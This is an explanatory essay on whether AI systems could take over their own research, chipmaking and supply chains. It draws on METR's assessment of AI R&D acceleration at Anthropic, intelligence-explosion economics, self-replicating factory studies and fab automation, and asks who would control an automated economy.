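# Could AI systems build and manufacture themselves, and who would then control the economy?

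## What it takes to make an AI system, and what "building itself" can mean

Self-building AI is the idea that AI, together with the robots and factories it operates, could produce more and better AI without human workers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) opens its argument with this passage. Good was writing about design, but AI also needs a building full of chips and a power supply, which depend on a very long supply chain. Forecasters and economists now disagree about whether machines could take over that supply chain too, and about what would happen to people who live by their work if they did.

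### From the model back to the mine

A trained language model such as Claude or GPT is a set of files holding a vast number of numerical settings, called weights. Training passes text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time so that its outputs improve. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents now write and run code for this work and carry out experiments, though people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

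The files do nothing until a computer runs them. That takes a data centre, a building that holds thousands of specialised chips and their cooling, cabling and electrical equipment. Its capacity, called compute, is the number of operations it can perform each second. Construction crews build the data centre, technicians replace failed parts, and the network outside also depends on people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how long AI will need people for such work, between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist. Lee's examples of work that needs a person on site include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

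Google and other companies design AI chips, but they rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make the most advanced ones in factories called fabs. A fab prints many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC reports a capacity of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, and nine of the fourteen fabs included in that figure are in Taiwan. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reported in August 2026 that the company employs more than 90,000 people.

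Fabs build chips in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, bake and develop it to fix the pattern, and etch away the excess. They may also bombard the surface with ions to tune its electrical properties. Then they strip off the remaining coating and start on the next layer. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

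Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab, and that people remain because equipment breaks and fixing it takes very specific knowledge. In his debate with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might then need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Cotra replies that AI systems could train on that knowledge directly, since automating it would be profitable, or could learn fast enough to rediscover it by trial and error.

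A lithography machine projects the pattern, and the finest patterns need one that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these EUV machines. Each weighs 180 tonnes and contains more than 100,000 parts, according to TRUMPF, the German firm that makes the laser; another German firm, Zeiss, makes the optics. ASML has over 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. It can raise output only gradually, and heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) points to its dependence on suppliers such as Zeiss and TRUMPF. The machines still need people after they arrive at the fab. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer in Arizona whose day begins at seven with a report on customer problems from the previous twelve hours.

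Earlier in the supply chain, manufacturers melt very pure silicon in a crucible, dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly draw out a single large crystal, the ingot, which they slice into wafers. The crucible also has to be extremely pure, and the best raw material for it is quartz from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which the American Ceramic Society describes as the purest natural quartz known. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2024 that two companies mining the deposit supply about 95% of the world's ultra-high-purity quartz. The remnants of Hurricane Helene disrupted both companies that year.

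High-purity quartz has no economic substitute for most uses, according to Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary from February 2026. Factory-grown quartz could replace it, but is expensive. China announced large reserves in April 2025, but in early tests that quartz was slightly less pure than Spruce Pine's. An automated chip industry would therefore need an automated quartz mine or an affordable alternative to mined quartz.

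Every one of these stages needs electricity. A single EUV machine draws more than a megawatt, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, writes in ASML's report that world electricity supply is projected to grow too slowly over the next ten years if the energy demand of leading AI models continues on its present trend. Power stations in turn need engineers, line crews, transformers and control systems that contain chips, so chip production and electricity supply depend on each other. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. This makes it hard to say exactly what machines would have to take over.

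### Five different claims

People who talk about AI building itself tend to conflate these stages. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in that phrase refers to. The question is fair because the system that does the improving, the improved system, and the hardware they run on are separate things. At least five claims need to be distinguished.

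Copying a model is the easiest form of "building itself." Anyone who holds the weights can duplicate them like any other file, and so could an AI agent with access to them. But each running copy needs chips, so a company with only enough compute to run a million copies at once cannot get to two million just by copying the weights.

Improving a model is research, and in practice an AI system usually contributes by helping to train a successor with different weights rather than by rewriting its own. When the successor does this research better than its predecessor did, the resulting loop is called recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute notes that the term often means a loop that runs without human intervention, while Salvaggio connects it with AI's growing ability to write code unsupervised. In either sense, the loop can run without new chips, because better algorithms and data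 get more out of the same hardware.

An AI system could also design its own hardware, but the design would only be a set of drawings and process instructions. Even if the design were flawless, a fab would still need months to make the chips.

"Building itself" can also mean manufacturing the hardware, with machines mining the quartz, growing the silicon ingots, making the chips and building the next chip factory.

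Doing all of this with no human labour is a stricter condition than it may sound. Lee argues that a robot might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile and still need a person there for the last 1%. Across all the inputs of a modern economy, such cases add up to a large number of people, perhaps many millions. An economy could therefore be very highly automated and still stop without its workers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) uses the title term for the end point, an AI population that could keep growing if every human died. Cotra proposes it as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to do the work people do at a competitive cost.

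### Measuring dependence on people

Between "people do the work" and "people are unnecessary" there is a lot of room, and Cotra has proposed three markers for it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence she first divides the field into two sectors. AI research is the work of inventing and training better models. AI production is everything physical that goes into making and running them: mines, fabs and their equipment, data centres, power plants, and the robots that would maintain it all. (Chip design fits awkwardly. It is desk work, but it belongs to the chip industry, which Cotra puts under production.)

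Cotra then asks what would happen to any sector's output if all the people left. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle. She guesses that taking away the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farmers and machines are complements, each making the other more productive.

Write *H* for the share of output a sector would lose without its people, and *M* for the share it would lose without its AI systems. Cotra's thresholds are then:

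- adequacy, when *H* first drops below 100%, so that machines can just barely produce something by themselves;
- parity, when *M* first exceeds *H*, so that losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people;
- supremacy, when *H* turns negative, so that output would rise if the people left.

Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where computers playing alone win more games per dollar than teams of a human and a computer. The human on such a team can hold a draw by deferring to the computer on every move, but then contributes nothing.

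Parity is a useful threshold only if *M* leaves out the ordinary equipment that human workers would still have, and Cotra's wording does refer to AI systems. A fab without any machines makes no chips, so if *M* counted every machine, chipmaking would reach parity at the same moment as adequacy. Even with the narrower *M*, removing people at parity could cause a heavy loss, since they may still be much better at many subtasks. Cotra earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which progress would slow by less than 25% if the leading company fired all its technical staff, which is somewhat beyond parity.

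Forecasts of adequacy will also be hard to check. As Planned Obsolescence concedes, nobody is likely to hand a whole sector to machines that can only just run it, so AI systems could pass that threshold without anyone noticing.

### Three feedback loops

Cotra's thresholds describe how much a sector still depends on people, but not how automation in one part of the chain would speed up the rest. The most useful scheme for that is in the Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, which distinguishes three loops.

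In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other non-hardware parts of AI, and the better AI then improves them again. Fully automating this loop would replace the technical staff of AI companies. The main delay is training a new model, which takes a few months, though some refinements after training take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of chip factories (fabs) can make better chips. Installing the new technology in fabs and producing a stock of chips adds many months. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more fabs and do the mining and transport that fabs depend on. The extra chips are used to train and run better AI, which designs better robots. New fabs take years to build.

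Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect automation to reach software first and chip production last. They class chip technology as "virtual" work, which AI could take over without robots. This seems to slightly overstate what AI could do without robots, because they also say that hardware experiments must happen in the physical world and that much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice. The cycle of designing and testing chips might therefore rely on people for laboratory work for quite a while.

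### The economic terms

Capital is what people have made to produce other things. Fabs, lithography machines, power stations and trained models are all capital. Economists usually count land and natural resources, such as the quartz at Spruce Pine, separately. An economy can add to its capital by reinvesting what it makes. Its von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which it could grow if it reinvested everything.

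Labour is human work. A firm can hire workers but cannot own or manufacture them, and a new worker takes most of two decades to raise and educate. A robot that does a worker's job is still capital, because somebody owns it and a factory can make more.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The labour share can fall while wages rise. If national income is 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60%. If income then grows to 1,000 and pay to 120, workers receive twice as much, but their share falls to 12%.

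A party's bargaining power is what it can obtain because others would lose something if it refused to cooperate. TSMC has a lot of it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard the company assert this power increasingly openly on its October earnings call, because of its technical lead and scale. Workers have bargaining power too. A farmer could replace any one of Cotra's farm workers, but together they could stop the entire harvest. Workers in a sector that had reached supremacy would lack this power, because a strike there would raise output.

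Ownership combines income rights, which entitle the holder to what an asset earns, with control rights, which let the holder decide how to use it. Different people often hold these rights. ASML returned €8.5 billion to its shareholders in 2025, and someone with a few shares received a tiny part of that. The same person had almost no say in the reorganisation that ASML reports announcing in January 2026, which could cut a net 1,700 positions. Giving every citizen shares in automated factories would spread the income but might do very little to spread control.

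It remains to be seen whether, and how soon, AI systems and robots will do all the work of AI research and production, and who would hold economic control if they did. Full automation would not by itself determine who held control. The same automated fabs could belong to a few shareholders or to a public fund with millions of members, and either set of owners might make the decisions themselves or leave them to AI systems.

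## AI that designs its successors

Software research is probably the most automated part of the chain. AI agents now write code, run experiments and fix the computing systems that researchers depend on. According to the AI Security Institute, AI also proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, though people still choose the priorities.

Code is the easiest part of this work to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks it implies a large gain in output. If each line is as good and as concise as those people wrote before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard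 economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree, and the condition is demanding. If an agent writes thirty lines where a person would write ten, the count triples but no more research gets done.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is whether the models now improve faster. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

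METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower number could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

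What looks like a steeper trend could also be a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that scored far above the earlier trend, was just larger than its predecessors and used more compute. If so, progress might slow again with later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models do not. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

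It is harder to tell how much of the extra speed comes from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that guess implies that AI raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives weight to METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration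 over the next year. But that finding and the 80% figure rest heavily on redacted evidence, so they deserve less confidence from outside readers than the benchmark trend does.

METR's independence had other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

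Anthropic had given a slightly lower figure in public, saying in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company conceded the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

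### When the loop feeds itself

Doubling the pace of research would already be a large change, though the pace might not keep rising. Each advance can speed up later research, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists use a short equation to weigh these two effects against each other.

Let *A* stand for software efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a sense of the speed: between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700. That works out at one doubling about every nine months. Let *E* stand for research effort, whether people or AI supply it. Then

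growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, since researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of *A* then speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ because research effort increases, and slows it by a factor of 2^β because new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

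Suppose λ is 0.6, so that doubling the effort raises the pace by 52%. If β is 0.5, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas reduces that higher pace by 29%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before (*r* = 1.2). If β is 0.75, the reduction is 41%, and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before (*r* = 0.8).

These small differences accumulate. If the first doubling takes a month, software efficiency would double 23 times within a year with β at 0.5, and 8 times with β at 0.75. Eight doublings would still make software about 250 times as efficient, so even a loop that is slowing down could bring very fast progress for a while.

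Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simpler version with no penalty for working in parallel, which makes the outcomes more extreme. They also start from a doubling time of one month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. That is physically impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to cause this eventually but consider it very uncertain how far away those limits are.

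Researchers can estimate *r* before AI research is automated, because the same ratio applies when people do the work. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, image recognition software doubled in efficiency about every 15 months. If the cumulative research behind it had doubled every 20 months, *r* would have been 20/15, or about 1.3. Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which puts *r* above 1.

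The historical estimate of *r* is decent evidence, but it could easily be too high. Researchers in those years also had rapidly growing amounts of compute for their experiments. If that compute contributed to the progress, an estimate that counts only researchers attributes all of the progress to them and overstates *r* for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

Full automation is also a strong assumption. While people still do part of the work, doubling *A* may not double total research effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software would have to raise effort by at least 78% for progress to speed up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies are to meeting a similar condition, which would require a one-point rise on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since the arrival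 of coding agents at 9%.

By that calculation, the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The paper dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment. Its 9% estimate is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it should be higher if the true speed-up is larger than reported.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speedup to researchers must be much larger. Researchers are only one input to progress, she reasons, so if AI doubled the overall pace of progress by speeding them up, it must have sped them up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

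The first step separates software from training compute. Both make models more capable, and compute kept growing at roughly its old rate. For overall progress to double in speed, software progress would have to speed up threefold if the two had contributed equally before, or 2.5-fold if software had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some doubt about METR's figure.

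Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times faster then requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises the figure to about ten because the faster pace has been using up easy ideas for months.

Cotra compares having ten times as much labour to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten researchers would get less done, because its members would get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of staff.

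Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. A sceptic might reply that the match is weak evidence, because staff estimates have a poor record. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected to the small sample and coarse questions of a staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Around the time of Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely.

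Cotra's figure of ten, which she calls very uncertain, also depends on its starting point. If that is 1.3 times the old rate, which METR also considers possible, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only two to three times.

She writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. This follows from the trend, but the trend covers one change of pace in one company's benchmark scores. For the acceleration to compound, the gains from better AI researchers would have to keep outpacing the growing difficulty of the research, and METR's public evidence is not enough to show whether they will.

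### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments. Even a million brilliant automated researchers would have to share the same chips, so most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce input caps effective research effort. The table shows how that effort changes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

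| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | no ceiling |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | at most 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' research compute per employee changed with the price of compute relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

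They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models, which get more expensive as the models grow. When they replaced raw compute with the number of these near-frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in the bottom row of the table.

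The two results differ so much because raw compute got cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Wages made up a shrinking share of research spending throughout the period. Measured by raw compute, companies were apparently replacing labour with compute as it got cheaper. Measured by experiments, they spent a growing share on something whose relative price was rising, so they must have had trouble doing without it.

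Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the −0.10 estimate because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

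Whitfill and Wu show theoretically that if labour and compute are complements, automated researchers on fixed hardware cannot produce an intelligence explosion unless each advance makes the next one easier to find. They consider this condition fairly implausible, and if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute an experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments as software improves. The months it takes to train each new model could also shrink as training becomes more efficient. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable for the same compute. If a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in a frontier training run, software progress doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run.

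A lot depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's compute give reliable results, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. People already do this to some extent. Automated researchers would escape the compute bottleneck if they became steadily better at predicting from small experiments, or at choosing which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu reasonably assumed that AI did almost none of the research before 2025, so data from that period can't show whether automated researchers will improve in these ways.

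METR's assessment bears on this indirectly. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the table's equal starting weights, no amount of AI labour could push research effort beyond twice its old level. Cotra's steps require software progress two to three times faster. If AI caused most of a doubling at Anthropic, labour and compute are probably not strong complements, at least over the range the company has covered so far. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out that more compute for experiments may also explain part of the doubling.

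Compute is only one of the possible bottlenecks. In a note, METR (2026) staff who worked on the paper with Cunningham also list data and the possibility that AI gets better at research on algorithms without improving much at anything else. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Human judgement might also remain scarce. If agents can do everything except recognise a promising research direction, the few people who can will limit the pace, however many agents they have.

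The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that such tasks test from the broader ones that matter in the rest of the economy. So an AI system could become extremely good at making training code run faster while improving much more slowly at running a laboratory or a mine.

### AI in chip design

Better chips would ease a shortage of compute, and AI has helped to design them for several years. To design a chip, engineers choose an architecture, describe its logic in a specialised programming language, check that the logic does what they intended, and turn it into a physical layout that a factory can print. Most of the well-known AI results concern just one of these steps.

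Google's AlphaChip, which company researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, arranges large blocks of circuitry on a chip. It places them one at a time and learns from a score based on the length and congestion of the wiring. The researchers reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in under six hours, and Google has used it in several generations of its AI chips. How much it improved on existing software is disputed. A group at the University of California, San Diego found in 2023 that older methods and a commercial tool generally did better, and Google replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips that AlphaChip relies on. People had already decided what the blocks were and what they should do before AlphaChip arranged them.

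AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is more general. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a forthcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models, which it runs on, by 1%. Whitfill and Wu cite this result as an early case of AI speeding up AI research.

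Designing a whole chip means getting every step right and making the steps fit together. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had done this for a simple processor. The agent turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout in twelve hours without human help. Verkor compared the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

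Unlike AlphaChip, Verkor's agent did not get the architecture or the logic from an engineer. But its design is still far from that of a leading AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and has to work with particular memory, packaging and software. The agent also designed for an academic model of a manufacturing process, which no fab runs.

That last difference affects how fast the loop can run. An agent can test a new training algorithm within hours and discard it if it fails. It can also simulate a chip, but a flaw the simulation misses may not show up until the first wafers come back from the fab, up to six months later.

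## Machines that make chips and robots

Chips have to be made in fabs, which people still run. To take over chipmaking, machines would have to run the fabs, build new ones, and build the robots that work in them. A machine can in principle build a copy of itself, and the argument for this predates the microchip.

### Von Neumann's constructor

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself without needing an endless series of plans. Such a series seems necessary because the machine needs a plan of itself, and that plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on.

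He imagined a machine in a reservoir where large numbers of simple parts float, of about a dozen kinds. The machine has a builder, a copier and a controller. The builder reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the floating parts. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller has the builder assemble a new machine, has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and sets the new machine loose.

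If the description covers the builder, the copier and the controller, the builder makes a second set of all three, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller puts the new parts and the copied description together. The new machine can then build another. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. It doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine uses it twice, first as instructions and then as text to copy.

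If the description also covers another device, each cycle produces that device as well as the copy, so a self-copying factory could make things people want. Von Neumann also thought that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only build things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build their equals or something more complex.

This answers the logical objection but leaves most of the engineering problems open. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that the design has no energy supply and no way to maintain itself. Its parts also arrive free and ready-made, so how much of the work the machine does depends on what counts as a part. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an extreme case, a robot that finishes a second robot just by inserting a fuse. The first robot reproduces in a sense, but someone else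 has done nearly all the work of building the second.

### The lunar factory and closure

The NASA volume came out of a 1980 summer study, in which a team designed a factory for the Moon that would start from soil and sunlight. A 100-ton "seed" would land and unpack itself. Some of its robots would use focused sunlight to melt soil into paving, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant to separate into useful elements. The factory, roofed with solar cells, would turn these elements into parts and assemble the parts into machines.

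The team wanted the seed to make another 100 tons of its own machinery every year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the study, calculated that output could reach about a million tons a year within a decade if all the machines worked together on each new machine. They described their figures for the seed's components as crude estimates.

Whether the factory could do this depends on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. Even a factory that can make every kind of part has to make enough of each, fast enough. It also needs enough energy and has to control the whole process, though the team allowed for people on Earth to do some of this.

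Engineers can try to supply a missing part by adding a machine that makes it, but the new machine may itself need parts that are missing. Suppose a design lacks 1,000 kinds of part, and making every two of them requires, on average, one more missing kind. The first round of machines leaves 500 missing kinds, the next leaves 250, and the list ends after about 2,000 kinds in all. If each missing kind requires one or more new kinds on average, the list never ends.

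Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90–96% closure was possible for particular products. Outsiders would have to send the rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts". Even 96% closure is not close to independence, as a simple example shows.

A 100-ton factory with 95% closure that could copy itself in a year would make 95 tons of the copy and get the other 5 tons from outside. If outsiders supplied everything the factories needed, the number of factories would double every year, from one to 1,024 in ten years. If outsiders supplied only 5 tons a year, one factory would be added each year, for a total of 11 after ten years.

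Wear makes this worse. If a tenth of the imported parts fail each year, every factory needs half a ton of replacements a year. Once there are ten factories, replacements use up the whole annual delivery and growth stops. If deliveries stop, the factories fail one after another, even though they can make 95% of what they need.

The typical vitamin parts were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They are light, so shipping them costs relatively little. They are also hard to make, and the equipment that makes them contains many precision parts and electronics, so a system that tries to make its own tends to need other parts it can't make.

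NASA's team found a similar pattern with chemical elements. A factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. Reaching 100% would take 45 kilograms for a factory made from 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in an estimate based on American industry. The team concluded that importing the last 5–10% might well be cheaper.

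Chips have become much harder to make since then. The study allowed about seven tonnes for the equipment to make the lunar factory's electronics, but a single EUV lithography machine weighs more than the entire seed. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, Ellery hopes that 3D printing of motors and electronics will make a self-replicating machine possible, but printing a working circuit is much easier than printing a leading AI chip.

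A compact factory that makes everything it needs, including advanced chips, therefore looks out of reach for now. But a self-sufficient system doesn't have to be compact. Freitas and Zachary point out that the industrial economy as a whole already makes all of its own machines, though they did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) likewise expects that individual robots probably won't copy themselves, and that a large set of factories would reproduce collectively, each making parts for the others. Such a set of factories already exists on Earth, but it still depends on human labour, which it can't produce.

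### Where fabs still need people

In the most advanced factories, much of this labour is maintenance. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, fabs already use robots to handle wafers and to monitor conditions on the production floor and in the sub-fab, the level below it that houses pumps and other support equipment. But the machines need regular inspection, calibration and new parts to prevent breakdowns. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported in April 2026 that this preventive maintenance still relies heavily on manual work and is a key obstacle to fully autonomous fabs.

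Samsung aims to have unmanned fabs by 2030, according to Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030*. It has set up an organisation to develop robots for its fabs, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to be its first target. Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly agreeing on charging standards for the mobile robots in their fabs, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*. Samsung's 2030 goal looks ambitious, given that the industry is still settling these standards.

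Even an "unmanned" fab may have a staff. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry*, an engineering executive at the chip packaging company Amkor explains that a fully automated factory can have an empty production floor while people still oversee the control systems and maintain the equipment. Such a factory might not have reached what Cotra calls adequacy. It could run with a tenth of its former workforce but lose all its output a few weeks or months after those workers left.

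An automated fab would also depend on its equipment suppliers. A fab can't make lithography machines, so it needs ASML's, just as the lunar factory needs its vitamin parts. ASML in turn depends on thousands of suppliers.

This concentration could help or hinder automation. There are few sites to automate, and each is valuable enough to justify a large effort. But a company that builds a small number of very complicated machines offers robots little repetitive work to learn from. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier suggested that training AI on the exact process inside a chip fab might be worth the cost, but that there may be less incentive to do so for thousands of obscure suppliers.

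Cotra argues that general-purpose robots would do much of this work, so nobody would have to automate each supplier separately. She expects physical work to follow a similar course to software, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess using methods specific to each task. Models trained on a very broad range of text then became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Her analogy is reasonable, but those models were able to learn from the internet, and nobody has a comparable record of how people repair things.

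### What the workers know

Lee's thought experiment, in which every semiconductor worker vanishes and only the machines and textbooks remain, shows a different obstacle: the need for tacit knowledge. This knowledge is spread among thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem. Even robots with perfect hands would face this obstacle if nobody had taught them what these people know.

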